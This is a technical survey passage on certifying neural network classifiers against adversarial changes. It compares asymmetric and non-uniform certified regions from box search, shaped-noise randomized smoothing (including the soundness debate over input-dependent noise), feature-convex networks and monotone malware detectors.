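Some later methods avoid differentiating the output limits. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) search for boxes in which every input receives the same wrong answer. Their purpose is different, but the mathematical task is almost the same, because both require finding a large box on which the network provably gives one answer. Their program, PARADE, runs an attack many times, fits a box around the successful results and shrinks it until a verifier can prove that the network assigns the target class to every input in the box.

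After each failed check, the verifier supplies a linear function $L(x) = a^{\top}x + b$ that lies below the target class's lead over its strongest rival class. Over a box, the smallest value of $L$ depends only on the lower limit of each feature with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each feature with a negative one. The algorithm can therefore choose all the new limits by solving a linear program, which is efficient even with many variables. The linear program maximizes the sum of the box's side lengths while requiring $L$ to stay above a chosen value throughout the box.

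That value starts somewhat below zero. Requiring $L$ to be positive from the start would give a valid proof but usually remove too much of the box, because the verifier's function is loose on a large box and becomes more accurate as the box shrinks. A sum of side lengths also lets the program shrink a few sides to zero. This often removes the least total length, since fixing a feature with a large coefficient raises the minimum of $L$ more than trimming many features with small coefficients.

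Dimitrov and colleagues adapted Liu's method to the same task and started both searches from the same boxes. The two methods took similar time. PARADE succeeded on all 84 regions, with a median volume of $10^{184}$, and the adapted method succeeded on 76, with a median volume of $10^{46}$. This supports the shrinking strategy, but the comparison covers only regions of adversarial examples for one digit-recognition network, so it doesn't settle which method is better around ordinary inputs.

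### Growing a box until it touches the boundary

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, address the loose output limits directly. They call a safe box maximal if extending any side would include an input with a different answer. Their program, MaRVeL, uses a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming, which represents each ReLU exactly with a variable that can only be 0 or 1. These variables make the verifier much more precise, but they also make its result non-differentiable.

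When the verifier checks a box, it also returns the weakest points, which are the inputs with the smallest margin, where the network is closest to changing its answer. MaRVeL computes the ordinary gradient of the margin at these points, gives more weight to those with lower margins, and combines the result with the gradient of the box's size. It then moves every limit slightly and runs the verifier again.

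If a box fails, at least one weakest point is an adversarial example. The program returns to the last safe box and freezes the limits it had extended to include that point. It also freezes any limit that reaches the edge of the valid range. The search normally ends when every limit is frozen.

One of their examples has two features between −1 and 1, and the box starts at the input $(0.075, 0.93)$. The box first grows to the right and downward, and its top side soon reaches the second feature's maximum of 1. At step 89 the verifier finds an adversarial example at $(0.88, 0.649)$, so the program freezes the right and bottom sides. At step 90 it finds another at $(0.055, 0.649)$ and freezes the left side. The final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first feature and from 0.649 to 1 in the second. The input is 0.01 from the left side and 0.803 from the right.

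A maximal box is not always the largest one. An exhaustive grid search found a box around the same input whose average side was 7% longer. Across 100 inputs to this small network, MaRVeL's boxes reached 93% of the best average side length, while the earlier methods reached 26%. Much of this difference comes from the verifier, since even the largest uniform boxes were twice as wide with the exact verifier as with linear relaxation. The comparison also used a reconstruction of Amoeba, made by adding separate directional limits to Liu's code.

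Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the final box is maximal if the verifier is exact, the steps are small, and the program freezes as few limits as possible after each failure. In practice, they freeze every limit that could be responsible for the failure, because this avoids many failed attempts. On larger networks, they also treat only 200 neurons per layer exactly and stop each solver call after 100 seconds. The boxes are still sound, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they are maximal.

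### Boxes as explanations

Work on explaining a classifier's answers has led to a similar problem. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the answer, whatever values the other features take. Geometrically, it is a safe box with zero width in the listed features and full width in the rest. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) widens the listed features from single values to the largest intervals that still guarantee the answer. The resulting bounds are direction-asymmetric, since the original value need not lie in the middle of its interval.

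*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) computes these intervals one feature at a time. For each feature, it solves one optimization problem for the upper limit and another for the lower limit, keeping the intervals it has already found. This avoids testing many candidate widths, but the resulting intervals depend on the order of the features.

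In the two-neuron network, the order in which the features are widened strongly affects their limits. Suppose both features lie between 0 and 1. If the first feature is widened first, both can rise to almost 0.675. If the second is widened first, it can rise to almost 0.85, but the first can then hardly rise above its original value of 0.5. Both lower limits reach 0 in either order. Both boxes are maximal, but someone who saw only the second would conclude that the first feature tolerates no increase.

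*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that widen intervals in a fixed order. It instead uses interpolation, a technique from logic, to derive more general regions from the proof that the answer cannot change. These regions can follow a slanted decision boundary, but the formulas describing them are more complicated than a list of intervals.

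### Rotated boxes

Even separate limits for every feature and direction leave the sides of the box parallel to the feature axes. If a decision boundary depends on the sum of two features, a box can touch it only at a corner. Liu and colleagues therefore propose what they call oblique bounds, which add a rotation to a non-uniform bound:

$$\{\, x + A(r \odot t) : \|t\|_p \le 1 \,\}.$$

Here $r$ is the vector of half-widths and $A$ is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the box without stretching it. The entries of $A$ would also show which features must change together to reach the boundary.

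Existing verifiers can easily check a rotated box for a given $A$, because multiplying the first layer's weights by $A$ turns the problem into one about an ordinary box. Choosing $A$ is much harder, since an orthogonal matrix for a 784-pixel image has 306,936 degrees of freedom, compared with 784 half-widths.

Rotating the box can help a weak proof method even when it does not help an exact one. In the two-neuron network, the hidden neurons depend on $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Turning the box by 45 degrees aligns its sides with these two combinations, which makes interval bound propagation exact. The largest box it can prove safe then has twice the area of the largest unrotated box it can prove safe. However, among all centrally symmetric boxes that are in fact safe, the largest at 45 degrees has half the area of the largest unrotated one.

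No published method appears to use bound propagation to search for the rotation and the half-widths together, as Liu's proposal requires. Li and colleagues leave correlations between pixels to future work. The closest construction is in randomized smoothing, where *RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) studies certified regions that need not line up with the feature axes. Its certificate holds with a stated probability and applies to the smoothed classifier, so it does not provide a rotated box for the original network.

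Other researchers use slanted regions but obtain their directions differently. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) finds the largest safe ranges of changes such as brightness and contrast, which alter many pixels together. The designer chooses these directions before the search begins. Dimitrov and colleagues add an optional last step that cuts slanted faces into the original large box while keeping the certified box inside. These faces come from the verifier's linear functions, so the program need not search over rotations.

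Verifiers have also improved at checking slanted regions that someone specifies in advance. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) note in *Fit-LRP* that leading tools typically start from boxes parallel to the axes. Their method computes the usual linear bound on such a box, then finds the maximum of that bound over the true region by solving a few small linear programs. In one spacecraft-docking problem, safety required a function to stay negative on a region with octagonal limits on position and velocity. The linear bound reached 23.1 at a corner of the surrounding box that lay outside the region, but it never exceeded −0.82 over the region itself. This proved the property without splitting the problem further.

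## The case for shaping the noise in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design, whereas searching for a large box requires the network's weights and guaranteed limits on every layer. The usual smoothing certificate is a ball because the method adds the same amount of noise to every feature. If some features tolerate more noise than others, a designer can add more noise to those features, which stretches the ball into an ellipsoid.

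### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier $f$, called the base classifier. A program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of the input, records the class that $f$ assigns to the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class recorded most often.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer of $g$ stays the same within an $\ell_2$ distance of

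$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2. Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, programs often use the simpler radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The certificate must hold for the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed vote. Changing the input by $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The winning class loses votes fastest if the boundary of $f$ is flat and perpendicular to this movement, in which case $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ drops by $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. The class keeps its majority until $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ reaches zero.

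In practice, the program estimates $p_A$ from a sample. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability is at least about 0.989. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.29$, or about 1.15. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower limit is only 0.99993, which caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$.

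A large radius therefore needs strong noise, which makes images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10 with one pretrained classifier. At $\sigma = 0.25$ it classified 86.61% of images correctly but certified none at radius 1. At $\sigma = 1$ it certified 19.34% at that radius, but its accuracy fell to 47.98%.

### Rescaling the features

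*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) presents UCAN, a method that derives the certificate for shaped noise from the certificate for ordinary noise. Each feature $i$ has a noise multiplier $k_i$, so its noise has standard deviation $\sigma k_i$. The noise may also have a nonzero mean $\mu$. A noisy copy of the input $x$ is then $x + \mu + K\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers and $\varepsilon$ is ordinary noise.

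Now define a new classifier in rescaled coordinates:

$$f'(z) = f(x + \mu + Kz).$$

Adding ordinary noise to $z = 0$ and asking $f'$ produces exactly the same votes as adding shaped noise to $x$ and asking $f$. The standard theorem applies to $f'$, so the winner stays the same for every $z$ of length less than $R$. A step $z$ in the new coordinates is a step $\delta = Kz$ in the original ones. The certified region is therefore

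$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{k_i}\right)^2} < R.$$

This is an ellipsoid that extends a distance $k_i R$ along feature $i$. The same argument works for certificates in other norms, where it gives a stretched diamond for $\ell_1$ and a box with half-widths $k_i R$ for $\ell_\infty$. The largest ordinary ball inside the region has radius

$$R_{\text{ball}} = \min_i k_i \cdot R.$$

The proof also allows a matrix $K$ that tilts the ellipsoid. For ImageNet photographs, such a matrix would have more than 22 billion entries, so Hong and colleagues use only diagonal matrices.

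*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) had already proved an ellipsoidal certificate by bounding how fast the vote can change, as in a Lipschitz certificate. Hong and colleagues argue that rescaling gives tighter certificates because it avoids this bound. For Gaussian noise, however, the two formulas are identical, so any difference in the two methods' results must come from the networks and the choice of noise.

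### What shaping can gain

If the smallest multiplier is below 1, the ordinary radius shrinks unless the winning class gets a larger share of the votes. In the numerical example, the lower limit on $p_A$ was 0.989. With a smallest multiplier of 0.8, it would have to rise to about 0.998 to keep the radius at 1.15. For a given smallest noise scale, the ordinary radius can grow only if the winning class's share grows, because larger multipliers in the other features enlarge the ellipsoid but not the ball inside it.

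For a linear classifier and noise with mean zero, shaping never increases the ordinary radius. Take the earlier classifier with weights of 9 and 1 and a margin of 1. Its boundary is $1/\sqrt{82}$, or about 0.110, from the input, and ordinary smoothing with exact probabilities certifies this radius for any $\sigma$. With multipliers of 1/9 and 1, the noise affects the margin equally through both features. The certified region is then an ellipse that extends about 0.079 along the sensitive feature and 0.707 along the other. Its area is 4.6 times that of the original circle, but the largest circle inside it has a radius of only 0.079. A gain in ordinary radius therefore requires a curved boundary or a shift in the noise mean.

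Shifting the mean $\mu$ of the noise can raise the vote for the winning class by moving the noisy copies deeper into that class's region. It doesn't move the certified region, because $\mu$ does not appear in the inequality. The ellipsoid stays centred on $x$, so UCAN's certified regions are centrally symmetric, although the paper calls the method asymmetric. A tilted ellipsoid, as in RANCER, is also centrally symmetric.

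The vote alone cannot certify a region that extends further in one direction than in the opposite direction. Cohen and colleagues proved that if only the base classifier's class probabilities under ordinary Gaussian noise are known, the provable region is exactly a ball. Rescaling extends this result to shaped noise, for which the region is exactly the ellipsoid. Certifying an asymmetric region would require additional information, such as votes at other inputs.

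### How UCAN and ANCER choose the noise

UCAN's simplest option is pattern-wise noise, which applies the same fixed pattern to every image. The noise has zero mean. Because the object is usually at the centre of a photograph, the noise is weakest there and grows with the square of the distance from the centre.

Dataset-wise noise is learned, but its distribution is the same for every image. A small network with a constant input produces one multiplier and one mean offset per pixel. Hong and colleagues train it together with the classifier, using a loss that rewards correct answers on noisy copies and large multipliers. The reward for large multipliers can depend on the smallest one, to enlarge the ordinary radius, or on their average, to enlarge the whole region.

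Certification-wise noise differs for each image. One network takes the image and produces a map of mean offsets. A second network takes the image with these offsets added and produces a map of multipliers. The program uses both maps for all the noisy copies of that image.

ANCER also fits the noise to each input, but it runs a separate optimization for each one and keeps the mean at zero. It starts from a method in Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, which finds the single noise level that gives the largest ball around the input. It then raises the noise separately in each feature, never going below the starting level, to maximize

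$$R\left(\prod_i k_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. Eiras and colleagues call this quantity the proxy radius. It grows with the volume of the ellipsoid and equals the ordinary radius when all multipliers are 1. UCAN uses the same measure under the name ALM.

An ellipsoid can have a large volume even if its boundary is close to the input in some directions, so ANCER's optimization problem also requires the ellipsoid to contain the best ball from the first step. The program solves a relaxed version of this problem in 100 gradient steps, using 100 noisy copies per step to estimate the vote.

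### Results by radius

On CIFAR-10, Eiras and colleagues compared three certificates for the same networks, trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. The average certified radius was 0.722 with fixed noise levels, 1.117 with one level fitted to each input, and 1.449 with ANCER's shaped noise. The average proxy radius of the ANCER ellipsoids was 1.772. Fitting the noise level to each input accounted for more than half of the gain in ordinary radius.

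The effect also depends on how the network was trained. For networks trained to have large certified radii, ANCER certified 34% of images at radius 1, compared with 37% for fixed noise and 40% for a single fitted noise level.

UCAN's best results use certification-wise noise. The table shows certified accuracy at ordinary $\ell_2$ radii, measured on 500 test images for ImageNet and the full test sets for the other datasets. The last column shows the best result from either the methods that Hong and colleagues list or ANCER's own tables.

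| Images | Radius | UCAN | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 99% | 93% |
| MNIST | 2.25 | 97% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 83% | 85% (ANCER) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 81% | 77% (ANCER) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 77% | 53% (ANCER) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 73% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.25 | 65% | 23% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 62% | 70% (ANCER) |
| ImageNet | 1.50 | 53% | 61% (ANCER) |
| ImageNet | 2.00 | 50% | 44% (ANCER) |
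| ImageNet | 3.50 | 38% | 19% |

The headline improvement of "up to 182.6%" is relative. It refers to CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25, where certified accuracy rises from 23% to 65%, or 42 percentage points. The relative improvement on MNIST is 142.5%. Hong and colleagues quote 121.1% for ImageNet, but they use the volume measure for that comparison. The improvement is 100% by ordinary radius.

ANCER does better in this table than in UCAN's own CIFAR-10 comparison, where Hong and colleagues list 67% at radius 0.5 and 34% at radius 1. Those are ANCER's results for the networks trained to have large radii. With ordinary Gaussian training, ANCER reached 77% and 53%, and it beat UCAN at the smallest radii. The base networks also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

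UCAN reports 70% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, compared with 40.39% for SortNet, which uses a deterministic certificate, at the same radius. UCAN gets its $\ell_\infty$ radius by dividing the Gaussian radius by the square root of the number of features, so the 70% comes from the same certificates as its $\ell_2$ results at a radius of about 1.74.

UCAN's large gains in ordinary radius depend on fitting the noise to each image, and noise that is the same for every image helps much less. Dataset-wise noise improves certified accuracy modestly at ordinary radii, and the fixed pattern improves it slightly on MNIST but reduces it on CIFAR-10. Dataset-wise noise still greatly increases the volume measure. These results fit the smallest-multiplier rule, since one sensitive pixel with little noise reduces the ordinary radius no matter how much noise the other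 pixels get.

### When neighbouring inputs get different noise

Fitting the noise to the input creates a problem for the proof, because the standard theorem compares the votes at two inputs under the same noise. If the noise depends on the input, an attacker who changes $x$ to $x + \delta$ also changes the noise, and the votes at the two inputs come from different smoothed classifiers. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this problem. An input inside the certified ball of $x$ may have its own best noise level, and the classifier smoothed at that level may give a different answer.

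Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how similar the noise levels at two inputs must be for a certificate to be possible. As in the standard proof, they considered the worst base classifier consistent with the vote, but they allowed the second input to use a different noise level. For CIFAR-10 and a vote of 0.999, no certificate is possible if the second input's noise level is below 0.953 times the first's. For ImageNet the limit is 0.994. These limits apply even when the inputs are almost identical, and the levels must be closer still when the inputs are farther apart.

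The limits are so tight because the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies in high dimensions. With 3,072 features, the squared length of the noise has a standard deviation of only about 2.6% of its average. Reducing the noise level by 5% lowers the average squared length by almost 10%, or nearly four standard deviations. A base classifier could therefore separate the two levels by assigning one class to copies with long noise and another to copies with short noise, and the smoothed classifier's answer could then change even though the image barely changed.

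An actual network may never behave like this, but a certificate that uses only the vote must cover the possibility. Súkeník and colleagues concluded that ANCER and similar methods had produced invalid results. There are four ways to restore a guarantee, each with different requirements for a deployed system.

#### Changing the noise slowly

Súkeník and colleagues vary the noise level slowly enough to account for the variation in their proof. The level depends on an input's average distance to the 20 nearest training images and changes by at most about 1% or 2% per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. The deployed system must therefore keep the training images and search them for every input.

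The certificate is sound, but the gains are limited. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method beat constant noise at low noise levels but was generally worse at higher ones. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

#### Remembering earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues instead store every input together with its answer and certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region, it must receive the stored answer. If its own region overlaps a stored region with a different answer, the program shrinks the new region until the two no longer overlap. ANCER adapts this procedure to ellipsoids, but abstains when a new input falls inside a stored region and its vote favours another class.

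This makes the certificates sound by construction, as long as the system keeps its memory, but it also makes the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive. An attacker who submits a manipulated image before the original can get the surrounding region certified as the wrong class. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a camera that controls entry to a building. The camera would have to keep the same memory for its whole working life, because resetting the memory would remove the protection around earlier images. Eiras and colleagues accept that operators should reset the memory when they update the model, and recommend ANCER for offline use.

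Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping regions with different answers in their experiments. This shows that the memory rarely affects results on ordinary test images, which usually lie far apart, but it is limited evidence about inputs that an attacker places close to an existing one.

#### Fixing the noise from the clean input

Hong and colleagues reply that UCAN needs no memory, because it chooses the noise from the clean input $x$ and uses the same noise for every changed input $x + \delta$ in the proof. Their theorem is correct for this fixed noise. But a deployed system needs a different guarantee, as Eiras and colleagues had already noted. The combined classifier chooses new noise for every input, so it may not be robust even though each fixed-noise classifier is robust around the input its noise was chosen for.

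A deployed system usually doesn't have the clean image. It receives an image that an attacker may already have changed, and UCAN's prediction algorithm generates the noise from that image. To use the certificate, the system would need the clean image, or noise settings computed from it and stored safely. This is possible if someone registers a trusted image before an attacker can alter it, but not for a stream of unknown photographs.

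The mean offsets make the gap more serious. Consider a base classifier with one feature that answers 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it. Suppose the generator adds an offset of $-10$ to inputs below 0.5 and $+10$ to those above, and the noise has standard deviation 1. At 0.49, the classifier answers 0 on practically every noisy copy, so the fixed-noise certificate has a radius of about 3.8. But the deployed system answers 1 at 0.51, because that input gets the opposite offset.

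Hong and colleagues observe that their trained generator produces large mean offsets to compensate for strong noise. They don't show that the offsets reveal the class in this way, but their theorem doesn't rule it out. UCAN's large gains are therefore evidence about classifiers whose noise is fixed in advance for each test image, not about a system that must choose the noise after an attack. The fixed pattern and dataset-wise noise avoid this problem because all inputs share the same noise.

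#### Certifying the choice of noise

Sun and colleagues prove that the noise level may vary between inputs as long as it is constant throughout the certified region. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose the level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Its vote gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the choice cannot change. The main classifier's vote gives a radius $R_c$ within which the answer cannot change for that noise level. The final radius is

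$$R_{\text{final}} = \min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

If the two certificates can fail with probabilities $\beta$ and $\alpha$, the combined one fails with probability at most $\alpha + \beta$. The system needs no memory and no clean input, but it has to run both classifiers, which adds about 60% to the computing time.

On CIFAR-10, this method certified 45.27% of images at radius 0.5 and 6.65% at radius 2. The best earlier method with input-dependent noise in the same comparison reached 39.15% and 5.31%. UCAN reports 68% at radius 2, about ten times this method's result. The networks and sample sizes differ, so the gap does not measure exactly how much UCAN gains by assuming a known clean input.

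Even with a sound certificate, adapting the noise does not help at every radius. With the noise fixed at 0.25, the pretrained classifier certified 57.02% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 45.27% for the adaptive method, but it certified none at radius 1 or beyond. Adapting the noise gives reasonable performance over a wide range of radii, but someone who cares about only one radius may do better with a single well-chosen noise level.

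Sun and colleagues use the same noise level for all features, so their certified regions are ordinary balls. Their argument would also work for shaped noise if the second classifier chose from a short list of shapes. It would not work for UCAN's generator as it stands, because the multipliers and offsets the generator produces can vary continuously with the image and need not be constant on any ball.

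## The case for fitting the region to what an attacker can do

The network determines the shape of optimized boxes and ellipsoids, but an attacker has no reason to stay inside them. Another approach defines the region by the attacker's goal and the changes the attacker can make, before anyone examines a network.

Malware detection is the standard example. A malware author wants a detector to call a malicious program benign and gains nothing from the opposite error. Some changes are much easier than others. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that ready-made tools can add sections to a program automatically, while removing an imported function requires the source code, which buyers of malware as a service may not have. An altered photograph has to look the same to a person, but the size of a change to a program hardly matters because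 nobody looks at its bytes. An attacker can add any amount of content as long as the program still works.

Attacks that work by adding content are older than research on adversarial images. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace them more than twenty years to Lowd and Meek, who got spam past filters by adding words common in legitimate email. Other researchers later inserted content into malicious PDF files and cut the files' scores on one detector from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

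### A half-space from one gradient

In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues use the attacker's goal to simplify the proof. They consider two classes and certify only the sensitive one. The network computes a single score $g(x)$ and chooses the sensitive class when the score is positive. The score must be a convex function of the input, which means that its graph may be straight or curve upward but never curves downward. Such a function never falls below any of its tangents:

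$$g(x + \delta) \ge g(x) + \nabla g(x)^{\top}\delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla g(x)$ gives how fast the score rises with each feature. Whenever the right-hand side is positive, the score is positive too, so the answer stays the same for every change with $\nabla g(x)^{\top}\delta > -g(x)$. These inputs form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, so one gradient certifies a region that extends without limit in half of all directions.

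The radius comes from the largest ball inside this half-space. A change of $\ell_p$ length $r$ lowers the tangent by at most $r\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_q$, where $q$ is 1 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, 2 for $\ell_2$ and $\infty$ for $\ell_1$. The certified radius is therefore

$$r = \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_q}.$$

The two-neuron network has a convex score, because the ReLU of a linear function is convex and a sum of convex functions is convex. If class B is the sensitive class, then $g = s - 1.35$. At the input $(0.7, 0.9)$, $s = 1.6$, so $g = 0.25$. The gradient is $(1, 1)$, and the half-space contains every input with $x_1 + x_2 > 1.35$. The certified radius is 0.125 for $\ell_\infty$, about 0.177 for $\ell_2$ and 0.25 for $\ell_1$.

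Reporting only the radius discards most of this region. If both features lie between 0 and 1, the half-space covers an area of 0.211, while the $\ell_\infty$ box covers 0.056, about 27% as much. The loss is far greater in high dimensions. For images with 784 pixels, a half-space whose boundary passes through the middle of the valid range contains half of all possible images, while a box with a half-width of 0.1 contains at most one part in $10^{548}$. The half-space is also not centrally symmetric.

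In a larger network, every weight that multiplies the output of an earlier layer must be zero or positive, because a negative weight would make a convex function concave. This limits what the network can learn, because the inputs it assigns to the other class always form a convex set, without holes or dents. Pfrommer and colleagues loosen the restriction for their hardest task with a fixed feature map, $\varphi(x) = (x - \mu, |x - \mu|)$, where $\mu$ is the average pixel value in each colour channel. The score is then convex in $\varphi(x)$ but not necessarily in $x$, so the half-space lies in the feature space, which has twice as many dimensions as the input. They divide the radius in that space by the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$ to get a radius for the original input. The constant is at most 2 for $\ell_1$, $\sqrt{2}$ for $\ell_2$ and 1 for $\ell_\infty$.

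The argument does not work for the other class, because a proof for that class needs an upper bound on the score and a tangent gives only a lower bound. General verifiers can still provide an upper bound, as linear relaxation did for class A in the two-neuron network.

### Results and an open problem

A classifier that calls every file malicious has an infinite certified radius for malware, so a fair comparison must also consider the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues set each classifier's decision threshold so that both classes had about the same accuracy. They used four tasks: telling handwritten threes from eights, shirts from T-shirts, cats from dogs, and one malware family from 24 others. Licensing generally prevents researchers from sharing clean programs, so the malware task used the most common family, Allaple.A, in place of clean software.

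The comparison included three kinds of randomized smoothing, α,β-CROWN, and a specialized method for each norm. For $\ell_1$, the feature-convex networks had certified radii similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks, and on malware their radii were about 100 times those of the smoothing methods. For $\ell_2$, their radii were generally slightly smaller than those of Gaussian smoothing. For $\ell_\infty$, a network designed for that norm outperformed them on digits and shirts but did no better than guessing on cats and dogs. The advantage in $\ell_1$ fits the formula, which divides by the largest entry of the gradient for $\ell_1$ but by the sum of all entries for $\ell_\infty$. α,β-CROWN needed a small network with one hidden layer to run in a manageable time, so its results partly reflect that network.

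In the malware images, each pixel stands for one byte of the file, scaled between 0 and 1, so a certified $\ell_1$ radius above 100 covers arbitrary changes to any 100 bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues do not expect immediate practical use, because reordering unrelated instructions can change far more than 100 bytes.

Low accuracy is the main weakness. Without the feature map or data augmentation, the network correctly classified 73.4% of the cat and dog training images and 57.3% of the test images. With dogs instead of cats as the sensitive class, the figures were 77.2% and 63.9%. A convex network with perfect training accuracy must exist if no cat image is a weighted average of dog images. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat image as a weighted average of the 5,000 dog images, and every attempt left a clear error. They posed training such a network as an open problem.

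They also proved that random data almost always allows perfect separation if there are at least as many features as examples. That theorem does not apply to the cats and dogs data, which has 10,000 images with only 3,072 values each. The evidence that a perfect network exists comes from the reconstruction test.

### Separate budgets for additions and deletions

Many inputs are lists of yes-or-no entries, such as which words appear in a document or which nodes in a graph are linked. An attacker can add an entry, changing 0 to 1, or delete one, changing 1 to 0. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) certifies that a model's answer will not change under up to $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions.

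Sparsity-aware randomized smoothing adds noise that deletes each existing entry, such as a link in a graph, with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing one with probability $p_+$. Using the same probability for both works badly because most possible entries are missing. In a citation network with 2,810 papers, flipping each possible link with probability 0.01 would add about 28 random links per paper, although the average paper has only 6 real ones.

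The certificate is easiest to derive when the noise only deletes. Suppose the attacker removes $r_d$ entries and adds $r_a$. A noisy copy of the original could also have come from the changed input only if the noise deleted all $r_d$ entries that the attacker removed, which happens with probability $p_-^{\,r_d}$. The worst possible base classifier gives the winning class all the copies that the changed input can never produce. It then gives the class only as many of the shared copies as it needs to reach its observed share $p_A$. The changed input produces a shared copy when the noise deletes all $r_a$ additions, so the class keeps its majority if

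$$p_-^{\,r_a}\left(1 - \frac{1 - p_A}{p_-^{\,r_d}}\right) > \frac{1}{2}.$$

With $p_- = 0.8$ and $p_A = 0.99$, this certifies up to 17 deletions or 3 additions. Even a unanimous vote would not certify a fourth addition, because the noise leaves at least one of four added entries in place more than half the time.

When the noise can also add entries, Bojchevski and colleagues group the noisy copies by how much more likely they are under one input than the other. There are only $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, however large the input is. The noise depends on the input, but the calculation uses the noise that the changed input would receive, so the certificate, unlike UCAN, does not need the clean input.

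The table shows average certified radii for changes to the words recorded for each paper in a citation network, with additions and deletions considered separately.

| Chance of deleting an entry | Chance of adding an entry | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

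Separate probabilities improve both radii in the middle two rows, so the larger budget for deletions does not reduce the budget for additions. But additions remain harder to certify, and added links are the hardest, even though attackers can usually add links more easily than remove them. Bojchevski and colleagues respond that the attack may already have happened. If an attacker added ten links to a clean network, the clean network is ten deletions away from the one the defender sees. A certificate for ten deletions then proves that the added links did not change the answer.

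### Detectors that ignore added content

A monotone detector's score never falls when a feature rises, so a program it flags as malicious stays flagged whatever the attacker adds. Expressed as a direction-asymmetric bound, the certified region has infinite upward limits and downward limits of zero.

Ordinary detectors lack this property because harmless features can cancel suspicious ones. Suppose a detector adds 3 to an app's score for permission to send text messages and subtracts 0.5 for each of several common libraries. Seven such libraries lower the score from 3 to −0.5. MalSets, the Android malware detector that Herzog and colleagues built, avoids this problem. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position, and combines these values with positive weights. Adding a feature can't lower any of the maxima, so it can't lower the score.

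Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets and twelve existing detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They simulated five attacks that could each insert up to 100 fragments of harmless code into a malicious app. None evaded MalSets, as its design guarantees.

Without an attack, an earlier monotone detector had a detection rate about 13% lower, because harmless features could not count in an app's favour. No detector in the new comparison beat MalSets both with and without attacks, probably in part because MalSets can use features that first appear after training. Such features made up 85% of the distinct features in the test period. MalSets still cannot detect malware that differs from harmless apps only by lacking certain features.

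Gimenez and colleagues give the general theory. If the permitted changes can never lower any feature, and the classifier is monotone in those features, no sequence of these changes can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. They also prove a converse, that a robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. This helps little in building a detector, because the transformed feature may simply be the robust detector's own verdict.

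### Weights taken from data

Defenders often do not know exactly which changes are possible. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, use data to estimate which ones are likely. They replace the ball with the set of changes that satisfy

$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ determines how much each change counts. If $\Omega$ is diagonal, the region is a non-uniform bound in which feature $i$ can change by up to $\epsilon/\Omega_{ii}$.

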